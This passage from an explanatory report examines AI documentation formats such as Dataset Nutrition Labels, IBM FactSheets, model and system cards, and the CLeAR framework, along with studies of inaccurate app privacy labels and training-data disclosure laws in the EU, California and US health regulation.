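If that pattern carries over, the Label's colored alerts are more likely to work than a FactSheet full of scores without a pass mark. But the analogy is imperfect, because a red light on food means it is high in something unhealthy, while a red alert on the Label means a problem has no known remedy.

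### When the label is wrong

Apple introduced privacy labels for apps in December 2020. Developers fill them in, and Apple does not verify the answers. In *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022) tested 1,687 apps from the German App Store. They planted 18 pieces of traceable data, ran each app without interacting with it, and recorded what it transmitted. At least 276 apps (16%) sent data that their labels did not declare. The true figure is probably higher, because many apps collect more once someone starts using them.

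Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Lalaine*, ran 5,102 apps and compared the data each app sent, and the likely purpose, with the app's label. They found at least one of three faults in 3,423 apps. In the table, the invented app uses the phone's device ID for both analytics and third-party advertising.

| Fault | Definition | What the invented label lists for the device ID | Apps with this fault |
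|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | The label omits the data item | Nothing | 3,281 |
| Contrary | The label's purposes and the real ones each include something the other lacks | Product personalization | 1,628 |
| Inadequate | The label gives only some of the real purposes | Analytics | 677 |

An app can have several faults, so the counts overlap. The total is 67% of the apps tested, but this isn't a rate for the whole App Store, because Xiao and colleagues focused on apps that handled sensitive data or whose labels conflicted with their privacy policies.

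*Honesty is the Best Policy* (2024) covers far more apps (474,669) but compares their labels only with privacy policies. Of the apps labeled as collecting no data, 97% had a policy indicating otherwise. Some companies copy their policies from templates, so the policy may be wrong rather than the label.

Many false labels seem to be honest mistakes. Developers often build other companies' code into their apps and don't know what it collects. Xiao and colleagues checked 18 guides that such companies provide for filling in the label, and found 14 incomplete, incorrect or vague. The analytics tool Flurry collected precise locations through 76 apps, but its guide did not tell developers to declare location data. A company that builds its AI service on someone else's model would face the same difficulty filling in a FactSheet.

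Food labels can be inaccurate too. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount that when the Food and Drug Administration randomly sampled products in 1994, it found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. Regulators later gave up random sampling.

False entries therefore don't set AI apart, but the difficulty of checking them may. A laboratory can buy a box of cereal and measure what is in it, and Koch and colleagues could intercept an app's traffic. A customer can use an AI service to rerun some of the performance tests on its FactSheet, but can't check the lineage section this way. Shen and colleagues explain that querying a model can't reveal whether people consented to the use of their data.

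### Labels in place of regulation

Xaq Frohlich, a historian of technology, warned in Time in 2024 that labels can forestall stronger rules. He argued that disclosure appeals to governments because it is, in media scholar Michael Schudson's words, "the least invasive action possible". Obesity and heart disease kept rising after the Nutrition Facts label appeared. Frohlich thinks the label's greatest effect may have been on manufacturers' recipes, though they often replaced one unhealthy ingredient with another. A label also can't help people who are too poor to act on it or have no fresh food nearby.

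The AI templates of 2018, which were voluntary and left much to the supplier, look more like the nutrition panel the FDA introduced in 1973 than the famous label that followed it. According to Frohlich's history, companies had to use the 1973 panel only if they promoted a food's nutrients or health benefits, and it gave them cover for dubious health claims. By 1989 the US health secretary complained that shoppers needed to be "linguists, scientists, and mind readers". Congress then made a uniform format compulsory, the FDA spent three years on research and consultation, and a multimillion-dollar publicity campaign introduced the new label to the public.

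This is an incomplete argument against labels. Diet-related illness may have risen for many reasons, and Frohlich doesn't identify a stronger food law that Congress abandoned because a label already existed. Labels can also coexist with strict enforcement. Shen and colleagues point to Mexico, where the government seems to enforce its food labeling rules more strictly.

Frohlich's narrower advice is sound. Policymakers should first ask whether disclosure could solve the problem at all. A Label can show a bank that its loan records contain few rural applicants, but the law determines whether the bank may use those records to reject people.

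### Three disclosure fallacies

Shen and colleagues examine laws that require developers of generative AI to describe their training data. They accept the comparison with food labels but use it as a warning, because they consider US food labeling poorly enforced. They identify three gaps that policymakers overlook.

The specification gap is the gap between a disclosure's goal and the information needed to reach it. Shen and colleagues list the minimum information needed for each goal, and some goals require access to the data itself.

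| Goal | Minimum disclosure | Is a written description enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Learn whether the data include personal information | How the developer collected the data and what they contain | Yes |
| Learn whether the developer licensed the data | Licensing terms | Yes |
| Find out whether one's own data are included | A way to search the data for a given item | No |
| Check whether test questions leaked into the training data | A way to search the data for a given item | No |
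| Judge whether the data represent a population | A large random sample, or all the data | No |

Labels and FactSheets are mostly written descriptions, so they can serve only the first two goals well, though the statistical modules of the 2018 Label went a little further. Shen and colleagues also give a reason to doubt the Label's premise that problematic data will probably lead to a problematic model. Representative data are neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because developers can give more weight to underrepresented cases during training, or introduce bias later even if the Label shows no problems with the data.

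The enforcement gap is the difference between what the law requires and what anyone checks. In the US, several agencies share responsibility for food labels, and from 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading ones. Federal law doesn't let consumers sue over a false label, but competitors can, as the juice maker POM Wonderful did with Coca-Cola. AI developers have an additional reason to withhold information, because an honest list of sources may invite a copyright or privacy suit that costs more than the penalty for disclosing nothing. This is a particular risk under California's training-data law, which names no agency to enforce it.

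The impact gap remains even when disclosures are complete and true. Readers have to understand them. Federal home loans, for example, come with 50 different forms, which overwhelm borrowers and don't curb predatory lending. Readers also need alternatives. If every model that writes good news articles learned from copyrighted text, a customer who objects to that has no good model to switch to.

Finally, the pressure on companies has to encourage useful disclosure. After a US law on sesame labeling, more foods listed sesame as an ingredient, because declaring too much was less risky for companies than declaring too little. An AI developer could likewise list thousands of sources in no useful order, or write only "publicly available online content".

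The argument is based on other industries, not on measurements of AI laws, which were very new in January 2026. It applies less directly to voluntary documents, since there is no legal requirement to enforce. The remedies are fairly modest: a clear goal for each disclosure, a common format on a shared website, and support for journalists, academics and nonprofits who can interpret the documents for everyone else.

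### The CLeAR framework

People behind the rival templates tried to agree on principles in the CLeAR paper of May 2024. Its 13 authors include Kasia Chmielinski and Sarah Newman of the Label, Michael Hind of FactSheets, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan of datasheets and Margaret Mitchell of model cards. CLeAR stands for comparable, legible, actionable and robust, and the paper pairs each principle with a competing aim and with examples.

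| Principle | Meaning | Competing aim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable | Documents share a defined format | Customization | Labels ask everyone the same questions, while FactSheets allow custom ones |
| Legible | The intended readers can understand it | Completeness | Meta's System Cards explain the Instagram feed simply but omit technical detail, while datasheets can be too detailed for lay readers |
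| Actionable | Readers can use it to make a decision | Privacy | A database of missing and murdered Indigenous people has a public data dictionary, but its keepers review each request for more |
| Robust | Someone keeps it up to date | Cost | On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the most useful parts of a model card (bias, risks and limitations) take the most work to write |

The framework helps a team see what it is giving up, but not decide how much to give up. Chmielinski and colleagues say that no approach fits every case, and they list how to balance comparable and actionable documents as an open question.

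They are firmer about the law, saying documentation "should be mandatory" whenever someone creates, uses or sells a dataset, model or AI system, whereas the FactSheets of 2018 were voluntary. They also call documentation "necessary but not sufficient" for accountability, because someone has to review the documents and act on what they find, for instance by handing decisions back to humans or taking a system offline.

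Mandatory disclosure makes the conflict between comparison and customization more pressing, because a regulator has to decide which questions everyone must answer. The CLeAR paper proposes a small set of common disclosures, including intended use and, for datasets, source and license, with further requirements for each area. It leaves regulators to decide those further requirements and which answers a company may redact as trade secrets.

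## Which formats companies and regulators adopted

Few organizations have adopted either template in full. The Data Nutrition Project and its partners have published a small number of Dataset Nutrition Labels, and IBM has turned the FactSheet into record-keeping software for businesses. Local governments in California also asked AI vendors the FactSheet's questions. The phrase "nutrition label" has spread more widely, but people often use it without meaning any particular list of questions.

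The influence of the 2018 papers is easy to overestimate. The Data Nutrition Project's website says "this area of work has inspired" projects including Apple's privacy labels, Google's model cards and IBM's FactSheets. This is a modest claim, because the area includes datasheets and other groups' proposals. FactSheets also drew on the supplier's declaration of conformity.

### Labels on a few influential datasets

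Papers and web pages from the Data Nutrition Project and its partners describe Labels for at least seven datasets: payments to doctors, COVID-19 figures, New York housing records, three collections of skin images, and LAION-5B, a set of more than five billion captioned images that developers have used to train large models. The total may be higher, because other people can use the Label Maker and companies can commission Labels for private data. In its plans for 2023, Consumer Reports listed a library of Labels for datasets that developers often use to train AI.

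The best-documented recent Label covers SLICE-3D, a collection of more than 400,000 cropped images of skin lesions from seven dermatology centers. Li and colleagues answered about 60 questions in the Label Maker, using the dataset's published description, its page on the data science site Kaggle, and letters from its curators. Two dermatologists who work on AI reviewed the draft, and the Data Nutrition Project approved the final version.

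According to the Label, the dataset has no record of skin tone, far more benign lesions than malignant ones, and no cases of some rare cancers. The Label advises against using the data to diagnose rare lesions or to build models for people with darker skin. It marks each risk green for "safe", yellow for "risky" or gray for "unknown". In 2020 the colors showed whether a problem had a remedy, so the new scale is closer to the traffic-light labels on food. Gray is a sensible addition, since readers could otherwise take a blank field to mean there is no risk.

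Li and colleagues also show how Labels can help developers choose between two skin image datasets. The earlier one, from 2020, contains high-quality images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that dermatologists use. SLICE-3D contains lower-quality crops that resemble smartphone photos. A developer making a tool for specialists would probably choose the 2020 dataset, and one making an app that sorts patients' own photos would choose SLICE-3D.

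More than 13,000 people entered a 2024 competition to build models from SLICE-3D, so a single Label could reach many developers. Li and colleagues, writing seven years after the prototype, don't report how many entrants read the Label, and they say the effect of Labels on dataset choice "remains underexplored".

The United Nations' Humanitarian Data Exchange, a site for sharing data about crises, adapted the Data Nutrition Project's ideas. Its team asked the project to find ways of measuring data quality, and the project described the results for the Centre for Humanitarian Data. The project tested a score on two datasets. The score depends on whether information about a dataset is available, not on what that information says about the data. An owner who admits that the figures are rough estimates could therefore score higher than a careful owner who wrote nothing.

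The project found that the measures most useful to readers were hard to produce for thousands of datasets. Numerical measures are easy to automate but can oversimplify, while written explanations take time and expert knowledge. The project advised the exchange to define the questions and let the organizations that supply the data answer them. It adopted the Label's purpose but did not put Labels on the site.

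### FactSheets as internal records

IBM announced in December 2020 that it would build FactSheets into its commercial software during 2021. Dobrin (2020), writing for IBM, said that a customer would choose which facts to collect, and the software would capture them as the model developed, then produce a report for readers inside or outside the company. Dobrin compared the reports to nutrition labels and to information sheets for appliances.

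The announcement cites a survey that IBM commissioned, in which 84% of AI professionals agreed that consumers prefer services from companies that are open about their AI. Professionals' beliefs about consumers are weak evidence of what consumers do. More relevantly, 68% of AI professionals at larger companies thought their teams spent a medium or large amount of time on documentation. Those teams had an obvious reason to buy software that would do some of it.

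According to *AI Factsheets*, IBM's documentation for version 5.4.0, the company now supports the product only within watsonx.governance, its software for overseeing AI models, and customers who installed it separately have to move to that software. A factsheet records a model's purpose and how critical it is, measurements of the model or its data, and the events in its development and use. When a user turns on tracking for a model, the software fills in a factsheet and files it in an inventory, according to IBM's *Enabling model tracking with AI factsheets*.

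Automatic capture is a good answer to a problem in IBM's 2019 trial, where developers had forgotten how they prepared their data. But the factsheets' readers have changed, as IBM names "validators and approvers" as users, and its *Collaboration roles for governance* lists the permissions colleagues need to view or edit the related records. If a bank tracks its loan model this way, its risk managers can read the factsheet but loan applicants can't.

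The bank could still publish a factsheet. IBM's *Creating and managing AI use cases* explains how to export a report as a PDF, and an administrator can change which fields the report includes. The exported copy may therefore leave out an awkward result that remains in the full record, whereas under the original proposal, every published result stayed visible. The software can produce a public declaration, but it works mainly as an internal record.

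Public examples of FactSheets come largely from IBM. OECD's *Use cases using the IBM Factsheets* (2023) describes one that IBM wrote for a sound-classification model, based on interviews with the data scientists who made the model. But for its best-known models, the Granite language models, which anyone can download, IBM publishes model cards, a rival format, on Hugging Face. This is practical because developers who browse the site expect model cards.

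### A form for companies that sell to government

The format closest to the original FactSheet is a purchasing form, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*. The city of San José started the coalition, a group of public agencies, which wrote the form for companies that want to sell AI to government. A footnote in the form describes it as "heavily inspired by" IBM's project.

Vendors fill in 17 fields, including the system's purpose, training data, test data, performance, bias and the conditions in which it works poorly. Six more questions cover monitoring, outside studies, accessibility and how the city can report problems. The coalition keeps the answers in its vendor registry and may make them public. As in the 2018 FactSheets proposal, the supplier describes a whole system and the customer reads the description before buying.

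The coalition also added its own questions, which require vendors to state whether they obtained all their training data legally and whether human corrections feed back into the system. Sacramento County's *AI Fact Sheet for Third Party Systems*, from 2025, is nearly identical and gives IBM the same credit. It omits the sentence about a registry and possible publication, so whether vendors' answers become public can depend on which agency asks for them.

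Both governments attach a sample in which an invented company describes IBM's sound classifier, but the sample isn't a very good example for vendors to follow. When asked how the city can flag problems, the company replies that a web portal shows the system's "impact on transit performance", which doesn't answer the question and has nothing to do with sorting sounds. In one field, the company admits that nobody has evaluated a potential bias toward voices and music. In answer to a later question about bias, accuracy or disparate impact, it offers results from a third-party study without saying which of these the study covered.

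The sample's performance figures are also hard to interpret. The sample lists an area under the curve of 0.968 and a mean average precision of 0.357, where 1 is perfect for both. A buyer might think the model is excellent based on the first figure and poor based on the second.

An invented case shows how both can be true. Suppose 10 of 1,000 clips contain a siren, and the model ranks all the clips by how likely they are to contain one. If 32 clips without sirens come first, followed by the 10 with sirens, the area under the curve is the share of siren and non-siren pairs in the right order:

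$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \frac{32}{990} \approx 0.968$$

Average precision measures how many of the top-ranked clips really contain sirens. The first siren is in position 33, the second in position 34, and so on:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\frac{k}{32+k} \approx 0.14$$

Someone who checks only the top 30 clips would find no sirens, despite the impressive first score. If a form collects numbers without explaining what they mean for the buyer's task, the buyer has to work that out, which is the hardest part.

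### Model cards, dataset cards and system cards

Developers have adopted model and dataset cards much more widely than Dataset Nutrition Labels or FactSheets, the two templates from 2018. Anyone who uploads a model or dataset to Hugging Face can describe it in a card on its main page. Uploaders usually write the cards themselves, and most readers are other developers.

Many of the cards are incomplete. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) examined 7,433 dataset cards. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had a card with every section the Hugging Face community suggests, compared with 7.9% of the datasets with no downloads. The section on considerations for using the data, where a reader would look for biases and limitations, had the smallest share of the text.

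Liang and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *What's documented in AI?*, a study of 32,111 model cards. The cards covered training most consistently, and environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least. The researchers then added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found that this was moderately associated with more downloads. Developers therefore have a self-interested reason to write cards, although more downloads don't mean that users made better choices.

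Leading AI companies also publish system cards when they release new models. OpenAI released one with GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic publishes them for its Claude models. The cards are long reports on safety tests, including tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons. Each company decides what its own cards contain. Like the first FactSheets, system cards come from the supplier and cover safety and security, but this overlap doesn't show that either company copied IBM.

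An outside index makes companies easier to compare because it scores them all on the same criteria. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored developers on 100 indicators. IBM came first with 95 points, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM's result suggests that a large company can disclose far more than most do, but it doesn't measure how well FactSheets work, since the index gives credit for information in any format.

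### Does documentation help the people who make AI?

*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed formats and 22 papers with evidence about their use. Only eight of the 37 proposals came with such evidence. The review identifies four ways documents could help: by informing readers about risks, helping teams work together, prompting developers to think about ethics, and reinforcing good habits.

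In the report version for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Winecoff and Bogen conclude that the evidence gives "mixed support" for these benefits. Staff often lack the time or incentive to write documents, and the work doesn't fit well into their normal routines. Departments also fail to pass information to each other. Developers who notice an ethical problem may lack the power to fix it. A better template could reduce the writing time, but it wouldn't give a junior developer the authority to delay a launch.

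Winecoff and Bogen chose papers for their review by relevance instead of collecting every study that met fixed criteria, and they acknowledge that other researchers might have reached different conclusions. They also point out that a company can document a system thoroughly without showing the documents to anyone outside, which fits IBM's product well.

### The phrase reaches Washington

At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether independent laboratories should give AI systems scorecards or the equivalent of nutrition labels. Fact sheets also came up at the hearing, where IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, testified. Blumenthal's idea differed from both templates because he wanted outsiders to do the testing. The term "nutrition labels" made the proposal easy to understand but did not specify what the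 labels would contain.

The US health department went into much more detail in a rule on health software that it finished in December 2023. Officials often compared the rule to a nutrition label. Companies that supply predictive tools with certified health record software must give users 31 "source attributes", including the tool's intended use, its training data and how well it performed in tests. A hospital could use these to check, for example, whether a tool that predicts infections had been tested on patients like its own.

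The rule required answers to questions like those in the 2018 templates, but the similarity doesn't show that it drew on them. In December 2025 the department proposed removing the requirements as part of a deregulation package. By then it was calling them "model card" requirements instead of comparing them to food labels, as it had earlier.

### Disclosure laws in Europe and California

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's AB 2013 mentions the Dataset Nutrition Label or FactSheets. Recital 89 of the AI Act encourages developers of free and open-source tools to use "model cards and data sheets", but recitals explain a law's purpose and don't create duties. The binding annex on high-risk systems also mentions datasheets as a way to describe training data, which gives them the clearest place in European law of the formats from that period.

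| Document | Subject | Who writes it | Main readers | Duty applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US source attributes | Predictive health software | The software company | Hospitals and clinicians | January 2025 |
| EU technical file | A high-risk AI system | Its provider | Authorities | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Model Documentation Form | A general-purpose model | Its developer | Authorities and companies that build on the model | August 2025, though the form itself is voluntary |
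| EU public summary | A general-purpose model's training data | Its developer | The public | August 2025 |
| California notice | A generative AI system's training data | Its developer | The public | January 2026 |

The technical file is probably the most demanding of these documents, but the public won't normally see it. The EU also postponed it (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The public summary is less detailed, but every developer has to follow the European Commission's template. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

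California's law has the best-documented connection to the creators of the two templates. According to Shen and colleagues, a judiciary committee drew on the CLeAR paper when it considered the bill. The committee argued that disclosing training data could reduce bias and problematic outputs, and ease concerns about privacy and copyright. So the creators influenced the case for the law, but legislators didn't adopt either group's list of questions.

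Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. It originally required developers to provide "a description" of their datasets, but after industry objections they changed this to "a high-level summary". Companies may now give a general range for the number of data points. Legislators also limited the law to generative AI, which may exclude many of the tools that worried one of its supporters, the California Labor Federation. The federation wanted workers to know what data was used to build systems that evaluate or hire them.

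The first disclosures varied a lot because the law sets no common format. OpenAI posted a short statement that it uses public data, data from partners, information from users and trainers, and synthetic (computer-generated) data. Google covered products from Search to YouTube to Gemini in one brief notice and acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item in the law. Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three disclosures is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

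xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law instead. It argued that the law forces companies to speak and to give away trade secrets, and that competitors would learn more from the notices than consumers would. The complaint about consumers has some force when a notice is as vague as OpenAI's. But a vague notice also gives competitors very little, so it is hard to see how that kind of disclosure would reveal a valuable secret.

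Enforcement is weaker than in Europe. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation under a general unfair competition law. Private parties can sue too, but only if the missing disclosure itself cost them money. A novelist whose books a company used without permission would have to show that the company's failure to disclose this use caused a financial loss, and would probably find it easier to sue over the copying.
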